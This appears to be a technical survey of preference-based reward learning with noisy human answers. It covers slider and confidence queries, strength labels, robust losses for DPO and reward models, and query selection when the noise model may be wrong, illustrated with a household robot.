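They simulated 284 users of a driving task with ten features. After 20 queries chosen by information gain, the alignment between learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with three-way choice. The appendix gives slightly different values, 0.90 and 0.79, and reports that the slider reached 0.81 after ten queries. The slider also helped with random and maximum-regret queries. But the simulations used the same noise for both formats, which assumes that people place a slider as accurately as they choose.

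In two user studies, with 18 and 14 participants, a Fetch robot served a drink and each person answered ten questions per method. The researchers then measured how well each learned reward predicted ten more slider answers.

| Study | Format and query selection | Log-likelihood | Rating of the robot's final path (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| First | Slider, random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
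| First | Three-way choice, random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Second | Slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second | Three-way choice, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider predicted answers significantly better than choice in both studies, and it still predicted them better when the test set mixed the two formats. Ratings of the resulting behaviour did not differ significantly between slider and choice. Participants found the slider harder to use and no more expressive.

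Giving each of the slider's 21 positions the same probability would yield a log-likelihood of about −30 on ten answers, if the logarithms are natural. The best method barely beats that baseline, and the choice-based learners score far below it, which suggests that they were overconfident.

One likely cause is the noise level. Wilde and colleagues fixed its standard deviation at 0.35 for everyone, the value that best fitted a pilot with three people. That is about a sixth of the slider's length. They concede that such a high value suggests the model "may be inaccurate", and propose learning the noise during the session. For the household robot with S = 10, an error of 0.35 is 3.5 seconds. One slider answer would then carry only a third as much information as a yes-or-no answer at a tie from someone with β = 1, so a slider is worth using only if placing it adds little noise of its own.

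### Confidence reports

A robot can also ask "how sure are you?" after each yes or no. The simplest way to use the reply is to give each confidence level its own rationality coefficient, such as 1 for "sure" and 0.3 for "not sure". Another way is to treat confidence as a grade, so that "not sure" means an impression close to zero. The two methods can lead to quite different conclusions. The table shows the robot's belief after the person accepts a 4-second wait but says they are not sure. In the second row, "not sure" means an impression within 2 seconds of zero.

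| How the robot reads "yes, not sure" | θ = 1 | θ = 3 | θ = 5 | θ = 7 | θ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy answer, β = 0.3 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| A small difference | 4% | 22% | 47% | 22% | 4% |

Under the first reading, 9 seconds is still the most likely value. Under the second, the hesitation is evidence against 9 seconds, since someone with θ = 9 would have accepted without much doubt. The first reading is right if the doubt comes from distraction or a poor view of the options, and the second is right if it comes from the options being close. The robot can tell which is right by checking whether the doubtful answers cluster near the tie, as they should under the second reading.

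Repeated pairs can also test whether confidence means anything. If two independent answers at some confidence level agree with probability a, each is right with probability

p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1)).

This formula applies only when the person reports the same confidence both times, so the robot should count only those repeats. Suppose the person with β = 1 answers a 3-second offer, where d is 2, and says "sure" whenever the impression is more than 2 seconds from zero. Their sure answers are right 96.5% of the time, so the formula predicts 93% agreement, which is the rate when both answers are "sure". If the robot accepts any second answer after a "sure" one, agreement is only 85%, because the second impression is often weaker than the first. The robot would then wrongly conclude that the person overstates their confidence. When both answers are "not sure", they agree 67% of the time. About 16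 matching repeats at each level would separate the 93% and 67% rates by two standard errors.

If the rates are equal, the robot should ignore the confidence reports. As with other repeated pairs, it should swap the order of the options between repeats. It needs two different offers to turn a confidence level into a coefficient.

Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that asking for strength takes extra effort and relies on people judging their own preferences well. They consider using response time instead, because quick answers often indicate strong preferences. Measuring response time requires no extra effort from the person, but it also depends on the person's speed and the question's complexity.

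### Choices under stated odds

Choices that involve gambles can reveal the size of a reward difference even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the person likes A best, B next and C least, and the robot offers either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability q and otherwise C. If the person is indifferent at q = 0.8, then B lies 80% of the way from C to A in reward. The robot can therefore learn the size of the difference from the value of q at which the person switches, without having to infer it from their error rate.

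*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a related result for a learner that watches decisions and asks no questions. Its main example is a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c, so the best rule is to treat when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 20% regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would make the same decisions and the learner could not infer c.

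To learn c to within ε, with a failure probability of η, the learner needs at most

ln(2/η)/(p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the doctor's threshold. When the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If few cases fall near the threshold, the number rises. The informative decisions are once again the near ties.

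The result also covers some flawed decision-makers. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and the learner is told this, the learner can recalculate the probabilities from those two measurements and needs about as many decisions as before. If it isn't told which measurements the doctor uses, the required number of decisions can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

However, Laidlaw and Russell assume that the person makes no random errors. Their learner picks any threshold consistent with all the decisions, so a single mistake can leave it with no threshold to pick. They also assume that the learner knows the odds and that the person maximises expected utility. They prefer observation to questions partly because people may judge described odds differently from odds they have experienced. This could also be a problem for any robot that puts gambles into its queries.

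The household robot could offer one more centimetre for certain or a chance q of saving 10 seconds. A person with θ = 5 who weighs odds correctly switches to the gamble at q = 0.5. If they instead weight probabilities by the prospect-theory formula from the gambling experiment, with γ = 0.5, they switch at q = 0.62 and the robot learns a θ of 6.2. More answers would not reveal the error. The robot doesn't need gambles when it can vary the wait. Gambles are more useful for things like chatbot replies, which have no natural unit of exchange.

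### Strength labels for language models

People who compare chatbot replies often mark one as "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to use these labels in training a reward model, all with constants that the developers set by hand. Here s is the predicted reward difference in favour of the preferred reply.

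| Method | Loss | Constants, strongest label first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, tried for Llama 2 | −ln σ(s − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling, used for HelpSteer2 | −m ln σ(s) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft labels | −p ln σ(s) − (1 − p) ln σ(−s) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Afsharrad and colleagues object that these formulas aren't based on a model of how people assign labels, but each formula does imply something about the labels. Scaling counts one "significantly better" as three separate votes, which makes the learner more confident but doesn't indicate that the difference is large. The margin sets a minimum difference but no maximum, so the loss doesn't penalize a reward model for predicting an enormous gap between replies that an annotator called slightly different. Soft labels set a target difference, because the loss is lowest at s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.9 for the strongest label and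 0.6 for the weakest.

Their alternative is *ordinal regression*, which assigns each label an interval of reward differences and learns the boundaries from the data. In the version based on the logistic curve, a label that covers the interval from a to b has probability

σ(s − a) − σ(s − b).

With one boundary on each side of zero, this is Rao and Kupper's model. The method needs a penalty on large values. Without one, if the reward model puts every training example in the right interval, scaling up all the rewards and boundaries keeps improving the fit, so they grow without limit. For the same reason, β̂ is infinite for a person who makes no mistakes in twenty calibration questions.

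Afsharrad and colleagues report that their results match or beat those of the hand-set methods on several benchmarks, and that their models predict the label to within one level about 85% of the time on new data. That measure is loose, because it counts a prediction of "about equal" as a success when the annotator chose the mildest preference.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model that gives each reply its own probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The model learns from comparisons by raising the probability that the preferred reply gets the higher rating. A second version also uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad". In models of four sizes, the labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The paper leaves a fourth benchmark out of that average because of data contamination. If it is included, three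 of the four models score slightly lower with the labels than without them.

The paper presents the spread of each distribution as a measure of uncertainty. But its analysis shows that training on comparisons pushes preferred replies towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom, so the spread may shrink even when people barely prefer one reply to the other.

A judge can also signal near-equality by saying nothing. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked language models to explain how two texts differ. When a model did not mention a feature, they took that as evidence that the texts were similar on it. Their formula for the probability that a feature goes unmentioned has the same form as Davidson's for a tie. It includes a constant for how readily the judge mentions each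 feature, and the full model also estimates position bias. The judges were not human and the aim was to discover features, but a reward learner could also estimate such habits instead of assuming them.

### Personal response styles

People differ in how readily they use strong words. Suppose the robot assumes the five-grade scale from the first table, with boundaries at 1 and 3 seconds on each side, but questions someone whose boundaries are at 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. On a 2-second offer, this person says "definitely yes" 82% of the time, while the robot predicts 50% for θ = 5. After many such answers the robot learns a θ of about 6.4, whereas it would have learned 5 from the same person's plain yes-or-no answers.

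Near ties also protect the robot against this mistake. On offers at 5 seconds, an emphatic person exaggerates equally in both directions, so the estimate stays at 5. The robot can also detect the emphatic style from those answers, because at an exact tie a person with the assumed boundaries says "definitely" in either direction 9% of the time, and the emphatic person does so 36% of the time.

The training methods for language models described above use one set of constants or boundaries for all annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid comparing annotators with each other. Their method sorts each person's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, and uses only that order. If one annotator's two comparisons have predicted differences s₁ and s₂, and the first seemed stronger, the probability of what the learner observed is

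e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

The first factor is higher when the model makes s₁ the larger difference, and the second is the ordinary logistic rule. An emphatic annotator and a reserved one supply the same information if they rank their preferences the same way, so the method needs no boundaries.

In tests where simulated response times varied from person to person, the method matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit. For language models, the researchers measured strength of preference by agreement between annotators, so that test gives little evidence of how well a person's own stated strength would work.

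With only one person to question, the household robot can learn the boundaries along with θ and β. In a session of forty questions, a single "about equal" threshold is safer than five grades, because it adds only one unknown and gives most of the extra information near ties. If the robot uses more grades, it should keep its offers balanced on both sides of the estimate so that exaggeration cancels. Balance doesn't help if the boundaries are lopsided. If a person says "about equal" for impressions between −1.5 and 0.5 seconds, the estimate shifts by half a second, as it would with any other position bias, and the robot still has to swap the order of the options to remove the shift.

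## Likelihoods that limit the damage from a wrong noise model

After the household robot has collected its answers, it can still change the likelihood it uses to interpret them. The simplest change is to keep the logistic curve but set β̂ below the best guess of β. Lapses in 10% of answers and a gradual indifference zone of one second together reduce the slope at a tie to 0.71 of its logistic value. If a person with β = 1 has both faults, setting β̂ = 0.7 therefore keeps the effective overestimation ratio k just below 1.

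If the person has neither fault, k is 0.7 and the robot is merely cautious. When it adaptively chooses near ties as queries, the variance of its estimate is about 10% above the best possible, but it needs twice as many answers to report the same standard error. In simulations by Sloman and colleagues, this kind of caution also reduced the extra loss from adaptive querying.

A low β̂ reduces the influence of a careless mistake but does not cap it. Suppose the person with θ = 5 accepts an 11-second wait. That answer favours θ = 11 over θ = 5 by about 34 to 1 with β̂ = 0.7, compared with about 200 to 1 with β̂ = 1. Accepting a 20-second wait would favour θ = 20 over θ = 5 by about 18,000 to 1, even with β̂ = 0.7.

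### Averaging over a prior on β

A robot that keeps a joint belief over θ and β in effect averages the likelihood over β:

P(answers | θ) = Σ over β of P(β) × Π σ(βdᵢ),

where dᵢ is again the reward difference in favour of the chosen option. Suppose the robot gives β = 0.5, 1 and 2 equal probability, and the answers leave those probabilities roughly unchanged. After n near ties, its reported variance is about the average of 4/(β²n), which is 1.75 times what it would report if it knew that β was 1. Most of the extra width comes from β = 0.5. Without that value, the factor would be 0.63, and the robot would report less uncertainty than if it knew the truth.

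The choice of prior over β matters because answers to nearly tied questions reveal little about β and so hardly change the robot's belief. Suppose the robot has narrowed θ to 4.8 or 5.2 and thinks β = 0.5 and β = 2 are equally likely. If ten answers to a 5-second offer split five to five, its belief in β = 2 falls from 50% to 45%. If they split seven to three, it rises to 52%. Averaging over β therefore protects the robot only against values to which its prior gives substantial probability, unless it also asks questions away from the tie. A single β for all questions also cannot describe noise that grows with the dissimilarity D.

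### Tempering the posterior

A *tempered* or generalised posterior raises the likelihood to a power η below 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η.

Raising the likelihood to a power η gives Bayes' rule when η = 1, and the answers have no effect when η = 0. With a flat prior, a power between 0 and 1 shrinks all differences in log-likelihood by the same factor, so the peak stays in place and the reported variance grows by a factor of 1/η.

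For adaptive near ties, where the actual variance is k/(2 − k) times the reported one, setting η = (2 − k)/k makes the two agree. This gives η = 0.6 at k = 1.25, 1/3 at k = 1.5, 0.14 at k = 1.75 and zero at k = 2. When k is 2 or more, the gap keeps growing with the number of answers, so no fixed η is low enough for an indefinitely long session. A fixed η can still work for a short session. In the thirty-query calculation, the actual variance at k = 2.5 was about eight times the reported one, so an η of about 1/8 would have matched them.

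Tempering corrects the error bar but doesn't change the estimate. If β̂ is 50% too high, lowering it to the true value corrects the error bar and also reduces the variance of the estimate by a quarter. Tempering is more useful for errors that no value of β̂ can fix, such as a preference function of the wrong form. With an informative prior, however, tempering also keeps early estimates closer to the prior, because it multiplies the prior's weight relative to the answers by 1/η.

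Tempering only delays the loss of coverage caused by position bias. For the person with b = 0.4, whose answers lead the robot to 5.4 seconds, setting η = 1/3 raises the true coverage of a 95% interval after 100 answers from 48% to 92%, but coverage falls to 27% after 400 answers.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that ordinary Bayesian updating can fail badly even in simple regression. Half of their simulated points were scattered around a flat line and the other half lay exactly on it, while the model assumed equal noise everywhere. As the data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complex curves that predicted poorly, although the model included the flat line. With 100 points, a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η, predicted well when η was about 0.4.

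Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η according to how well the resulting posteriors predict each next observation. Treating η as another unknown in Bayes' rule did not lower it nearly enough. Their simulated data resemble a person who answers some questions perfectly and others noisily, but they drew their points at random, so the results do not show how SafeBayes would choose η when queries are selected. Queries between nearly tied options would probably provide little information for choosing η, since every η predicts roughly even odds for them.

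### Capping the evidence in one answer

With a lapse term, the likelihood becomes a lapse mixture,

γ/2 + (1 − γ)σ(s),

where s = β̂d is the scaled reward difference in favour of the chosen option. With γ = 0.1, it stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so no answer can favour one reward over another by more than 19 to 1. Researchers who work with language models usually describe the same noise as random reversals with probability ε = γ/2, and have proposed two other losses for it. *Label smoothing* trains the model as if a fraction ε of each answer pointed the other way, as soft labels do. The third loss comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, who subtract the reversed answer instead of adding it.

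The table compares the losses with ε = 0.05 on the 11-second mistake, where s is −6. The pull is the rate at which the loss falls as s rises, so it measures how strongly the mistake affects the learned reward. The last column gives the reward difference learned under each loss from unlimited answers to 3-second offers. The true difference is 2, and the person has β = 1 and lapses 10% of the time.

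| Loss | Formula | Penalty for the mistake | Pull of the mistake | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | −ln σ(s) | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Lapse mixture | −ln(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(s)) | 2.95 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − ε) ln σ(s) − ε ln σ(−s) | 5.70 | 0.95 | 1.44 |
| Unbiased loss | [ε ln σ(−s) − (1 − ε) ln σ(s)] / (1 − 2ε) | 6.34 | 1.05 | 2.00 |

Only the lapse mixture caps the evidence from a single answer. Under this model, the 11-second mistake is almost certainly a lapse, so it has almost no effect on the learned reward. Label smoothing instead limits the confidence of the fitted model, because its loss is lowest at s = 2.9, the same value as for the strongest soft label. But smoothing worsens the distortion from lapses, because lapses have already moved the observed rate of yeses towards 50% and smoothing moves it further. Near ties, smoothing also shortens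 the robot's steps by 10%, which strengthens anchoring.

A mistaken answer has slightly more influence under the unbiased loss than under the plain loss, but the correct answers cancel that influence. Averaged over random reversals, the unbiased loss equals the plain loss on the unreversed answers. The mixture likelihood lacks this property, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, but this does not make its fitted reward wrong. When the flip rate is right, the mixture is the correct likelihood, and the table shows that it learns the correct difference.

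Both corrections need a good value of ε. If the robot assumes ε = 0.1 when the true rate is 0.05, it learns a difference of 2.56 from the 3-second offers. No finite difference fits the 2-second offers, which this person accepts 91% of the time, because the assumed reversals would keep acceptance below 90%. Reversals remove information even when ε is right. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, they multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of answers needed is multiplied by the square of that factor, which is about 1.2 at 5% reversals and 25 at 40%.

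### Corrected losses for language models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines a reply's reward as a constant times the change in the reply's log-probability during training, and minimises the plain logistic loss. The version with label smoothing is called cDPO, and the version with the unbiased loss is called rDPO.

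Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and reversed 40% of the training labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, which smooths the labels. When they trained a separate reward model, smoothing raised the result from 0.78 with the plain loss to 0.87, and the unbiased loss reached 0.94. They had removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, so the test contained none of the near ties that an active learner selects.

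Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a similar comparison on 19,852 pairs of chatbot replies. The table shows how often a reward model scored each trained model's replies higher than those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, the method the paper proposes, adjust the loss separately for each answer.

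| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Here smoothing was worse than no correction, even though the researchers gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. On safety preferences, however, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that both methods slowed the decline as reversals rose to 30%, though neither stopped it. The evidence is therefore more consistent for the unbiased loss than for smoothing.

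Some comparisons also produce more errors than others, which a single flip rate can't capture. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison, which helps only if its model of those probabilities is right. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses for which ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) is constant, such as ℓ(s) = σ(−s). Random reversals then only rescale the average loss and add a constant, so the learner doesn't need to know ε. But whenever one option wins more than half of the time, the average loss keeps falling as s grows, so it can show which option is better but not by how much.

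Some recent advice on losses goes the opposite way. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that without a margin, a low logistic loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. They also warn that a fixed margin forces artificial gaps between near-synonyms, so they scale the margin by how different the replies are. The same problem arises with any near tie. If annotators choose one reply 52% of the time, the plain logistic loss gives a reward difference of 0.08, and a fixed margin of 1 nearly doubles it to 0.15. Mohri and Zhong also favour losses that rise more steeply with the size of an error, such as the cubic hinge. These may help a model of limited capacity rank well, but they would give a lapse on an easy question far more influence than the logistic loss does.

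### Filtering suspect answers

A learner can try to identify wrong answers and discard or reverse them, but Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well this works. Suppose the learner knows the reward exactly, sees one answer per question and assigns a reversal a prior probability of 50%. The best possible test for a reversal is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|βd|), which is 50% at a tie, 12% at βd = 2 and 0.25% at βd = 6.

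When reversals are rarer, disagreement with the model is even weaker evidence of a reversal near a tie. If 5% of answers are reversals and β is 1, an answer against the person's interest at a difference of one second has only a 13% chance of being a reversal. The chance passes 50% at 2.9 seconds and reaches about 95% at 6. So filtering can find reversals on easy questions but can detect almost none in the questions that active querying prefers.

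RW-DPO gives each answer a weight w between 0 and 1 and the likelihood

wσ(s) + (1 − w)σ(−s).

An answer with w = 1 counts fully, one with w = ½ has no effect, and one with w = 0 counts as the opposite answer. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 for most answers. In simulations with random reversals, the average relative error of the learned reward weights was 0.381, against 0.632 for plain DPO. The flip mixture with one rate for all answers did almost as well, at 0.385. Most of the improvement was in the size of the reward weights, since their direction was about equally accurate for every method. When the reversals depended on a feature of the options, all the methods learned a direction nearly four times as far from the truth as the one learned from correct labels.

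On the chatbot comparisons, RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO's win rate even though it chose which labels to correct no better than chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO when the researchers reversed no labels. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the wrong labels.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, built a filter for simulated robots that learn rewards from comparisons. It calculates the plain loss, −ln σ(s), for each answer under the current reward network and keeps the answer if the loss is below

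−ln ρ + 0.5ρ + cv.

Here ρ is the largest loss among the answers RIME accepted as correct in the previous update, v is the standard deviation of the losses, and c falls from 3 to 1 during training. The first two terms follow from assuming that no correct answer has a loss above ρ, so a wrong answer has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ). With ρ = 0.1, and leaving out cv, RIME drops an answer if the network gives it a probability below about 9.5%, but reverses it only if the probability is below 0.1%. RIME would therefore drop the 11-second mistake, which has a probability of one in 400, or 0.25%.

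The assumption about ρ fails near ties. At an exact tie, a correct answer and a reversed one have the same loss, ln 2, so no threshold can separate them.

Cheng and colleagues added the filter to PEBBLE, the method *B-Pref* used in its query-selection tests. They selected queries on which several reward networks disagreed. The table shows average results when the simulated teacher reversed 30% of its answers.

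| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Dropping the worst-fitting answers | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Simply dropping the answers with the highest loss, up to 30% of the total, gave much of the benefit. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME on Hammer. Label smoothing barely helped, although the researchers set it for a flip rate of only 5%. RIME also needed plenty of data, and at this error rate, halving the number of answers cut its success rate on the button press from 80% to 39%.

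This teacher suits a filter because it reverses clear comparisons as often as close ones. In a more realistic test, five students with no robotics background taught a simulated hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The test was small, and some of the disagreements may have been close calls rather than mistakes.

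A filter can also prevent a wrong estimate from being corrected. If the household robot estimates θ at 9 when the true value is 5, it assigns a probability of 5% to a refusal of a 6-second wait. This is below the 9.5% threshold, so the filter would discard the answers that could correct the estimate. To reduce this risk, RIME trains its reward network before the first query to predict how novel each state is, which gives the filter a better starting point than random weights. The lapse mixture is safer for a learner that keeps a full posterior, because the mixture reweights old answers whenever the estimate changes.

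### Dropping the assumed curve

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the probability of choosing an option is some increasing function of d. One of its methods fits the best increasing curve for each candidate reward. Another estimates the curve by smoothing the answers along the predicted difference, and is designed so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the reward. A third, based on ranking, seeks a reward that predicts larger differences for pairs where the person chose the first option than for pairs where they chose the second. All three methods recover the reward only up to scale.

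He tested them on 1,000 simulated comparisons with the choice curve

½σ(4(d − δ)) + ½σ(4(d + δ)),

which is the gradual indifference zone with even guessing. At the widest setting, δ = 1.5, the slope at a tie was about 1% of the logistic slope. DPO deteriorated as the zone widened, and so did the ranking method, which used a logistic loss in practice. The smoothing method did best at every width. Fitting an increasing curve was less accurate when the logistic curve was right, but its performance hardly changed as the zone widened.

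The household robot cannot use this approach with one-centimetre offers alone. If the curve can be any increasing function, it can also shift sideways, so θ = 5 with one curve predicts the same answers as θ = 6 with another. The robot must either assume that people are evenly split at a tie or vary the clearance. If the noise stays constant, varying the clearance also removes the effect of position bias on the estimate. With b = 0.4, the person is undecided at 5.4 seconds for one centimetre and 10.4 seconds for two, and the difference is the correct θ of 5.

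Kallus assumes that the pairs are drawn independently, shown in random order, and cover the options well. A learner that picks near ties based on earlier answers violates independence, and its data reveal only the middle of the curve relating reward difference to choice probability. The model also doesn't allow for noise that grows with D.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the choice probabilities with any suitable method and then finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1.4 for A over C. No scores fit all three, and the closest are 0.8, 0 and −0.8. These scores are a well-defined summary even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. The method averages the log-odds over both presentation orders, which cancels a constant position bias. Its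 confidence intervals require every pair to have some chance of selection, which a greedy query rule violates.

### Remedies against the six departures

Lapse mixtures, label smoothing and the unbiased loss all treat the two answers symmetrically, so under each of them an even split implies a reward difference of zero. The person with b = 0.4 splits evenly at 5.4 seconds, so all three losses give a θ of 5.4, whatever the assumed flip rate. They also give the wrong θ when lapses favour one answer. For example, they give 5.2 for someone who lapses 10% of the time and always says yes when lapsing. To remove position bias, the robot needs to include b inside the logistic curve of its likelihood and use answers from both orders to distinguish b from θ.

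In the table, "limits" means the remedy reduces the harm without removing its cause, and "error bar" means it widens the reported uncertainty without changing the estimate. The entries for indifference refer to a gradual zone with even guessing, since no likelihood can recover θ from purely random answers.

| Remedy | Wrong β | Wrong curve | Lapses | Position bias | Indifference | Noise that grows with D |
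|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low β̂ | Limits | Limits | Limits | No | Limits | Limits |
| Prior on β | Limits, within the prior | Limits | Limits | No | Limits | No |
| Tempering | Error bar, if k < 2 | Error bar | Error bar | Only delays the harm | Error bar, if k < 2 | Error bar, if k < 2 |
| Lapse mixture | No | Limits | Yes | No | No | Limits |
| Label smoothing | No | No | No | No | No | No |
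| Unbiased loss | No | No | Yes, on average | No | No | No |
| Filtering | No | Limits | On easy questions | No | No | No |
| Unknown curve | Yes, up to scale | Yes | Yes | If contrasts vary | Yes | No |
| Bias term, both orders | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

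## Selecting reward queries when the noise model may be wrong

A tolerant likelihood can't recover information the household robot never asked for, so the robot also has to change how it scores possible questions to guard against a wrong noise model.

### A choice between two noise models

Suppose the robot is questioning one of two people, both with β = 1, and can't tell which. One follows the plain logistic rule. The other has an indifference zone of half-width 1 second and picks either option with equal probability inside it. The table gives the Fisher information about θ in one answer.

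| Distance of the offer from the tie | Plain logistic | Indifference zone | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Just over 1 s | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 s | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 2 s | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A worst-case rule finds the least information each offer would give under any noise model on a list, then picks the offer for which this minimum is highest. Here that is an offer just over one second from the tie. If the person turns out to be logistic, each answer carries 79% of the information of a tie, so the robot needs 27% more answers than if it asked only about ties. But a robot that asks only about ties learns nothing if the person has the zone.

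The robot doesn't know exactly where the tie is, so it should ask on both sides of its estimate. Suppose θ could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds. An offer just below 3.5 seconds lies outside the zone for every possible θ, but if θ is 5.5, the offer is 2 seconds from the tie and the guaranteed information is only 0.10. Alternating it with an offer just above 6.5 seconds raises the guaranteed average to 0.15, because whenever one offer is far from the tie, the other is close. If the logistic rule was right, however, the robot needs about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many answers with this wider spacing as it would with offers at its estimate.

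Asking on both sides of the estimate also reduces the bias from interpreting answers with the wrong noise model. Suppose the person with θ = 5 has the zone, but the robot still interprets answers by the logistic rule. The person accepts an offer at 3.5 seconds 62% of the time, and from answers to that offer alone the robot would estimate θ as 4. With equal numbers of offers at 3.5 and 6.5 seconds, the two errors cancel and the estimate is 5. The robot still needs a better likelihood, because its nominal 95% interval is too narrow and would contain θ about 88% of the time. Asking on both sides may require no extra questions, since the forty-question plan already places 24 offers about 1.5 seconds either side of the estimate to measure β.

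The worst-case rule ignores how plausible each model is, so one far-fetched model on the list can determine every question. A robot that instead averaged the information over its beliefs would keep its questions at the tie until it gave the zone a probability of about 18%. Under the worst-case rule, adding a 2-second zone moves the offers out to 2 seconds, where a logistic person has to answer 2.4 times as many questions. A 3-second zone raises that to 5.5 times.

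The shape of the zone matters as much as its width. If the person becomes undecided gradually and guesses evenly, an offer at the tie still gives 0.15 units of information with a 1-second zone. No other offer gives more, so the robot should keep making offers at the tie. With a gradual 2-second zone, an offer at the tie gives only 0.04 units, while one 2 seconds away gives 0.09. Moving away from the tie is worthwhile only if the person's choice curve might be truly flat at the tie, which happens when the zone is wide compared with the noise.

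### Guarding against any small distortion

The real fault may not be on the robot's list. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, do without a list. They treat the choice of experiment as a game in which an opponent distorts the joint distribution of parameters and answers to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The opponent has a limited budget, measured by the KL divergence from the assumed model. The experimenter's best reply is to maximise *Sibson's α-mutual information*, which for a yes-or-no question is

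I_α = (α/(α − 1)) ln Σ [average over θ of P(answer | θ)^α]^(1/α),

where the sum covers the two answers and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger budget for the opponent means a smaller α. As α approaches 1 the score becomes ordinary information gain, and as it approaches 0 every experiment scores zero. The matching update rule is the tempered posterior of the previous section, with α in place of η.

The new score does little to move the household robot away from ties. Suppose the robot believes θ is either 4 or 6, with equal probability.

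| Offer for one centimetre | Information gain (bits) | Sibson's measure, α = 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.160 | 0.084 |
| 3 s | 0.072 | 0.038 |

Both scores fall by about half, so their ranking stays the same. When the belief is narrow, Sibson's measure is approximately α times the information gain for every offer, so the robot asks about the same near ties as it would if it used information gain. The opponent in this game can distort any answer, but erasing an answer's information uses an amount of budget roughly equal to that information, so ties are no more vulnerable than other offers. An indifferent person, by contrast, erases information only near the tie. For a preference learner that has nearly finished, max-min design amounts to tempering.

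Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on regression and A/B testing, with no preference data. In the regression, the measurements had more extreme errors than the assumed normal noise would produce. In the A/B test, the experimenter divided 100 people between two groups to estimate two success rates, which varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments, using the best design for each α.

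| α | Regression | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary information gain) | 0.257 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.256 | 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.250 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.247 | 0.075 |

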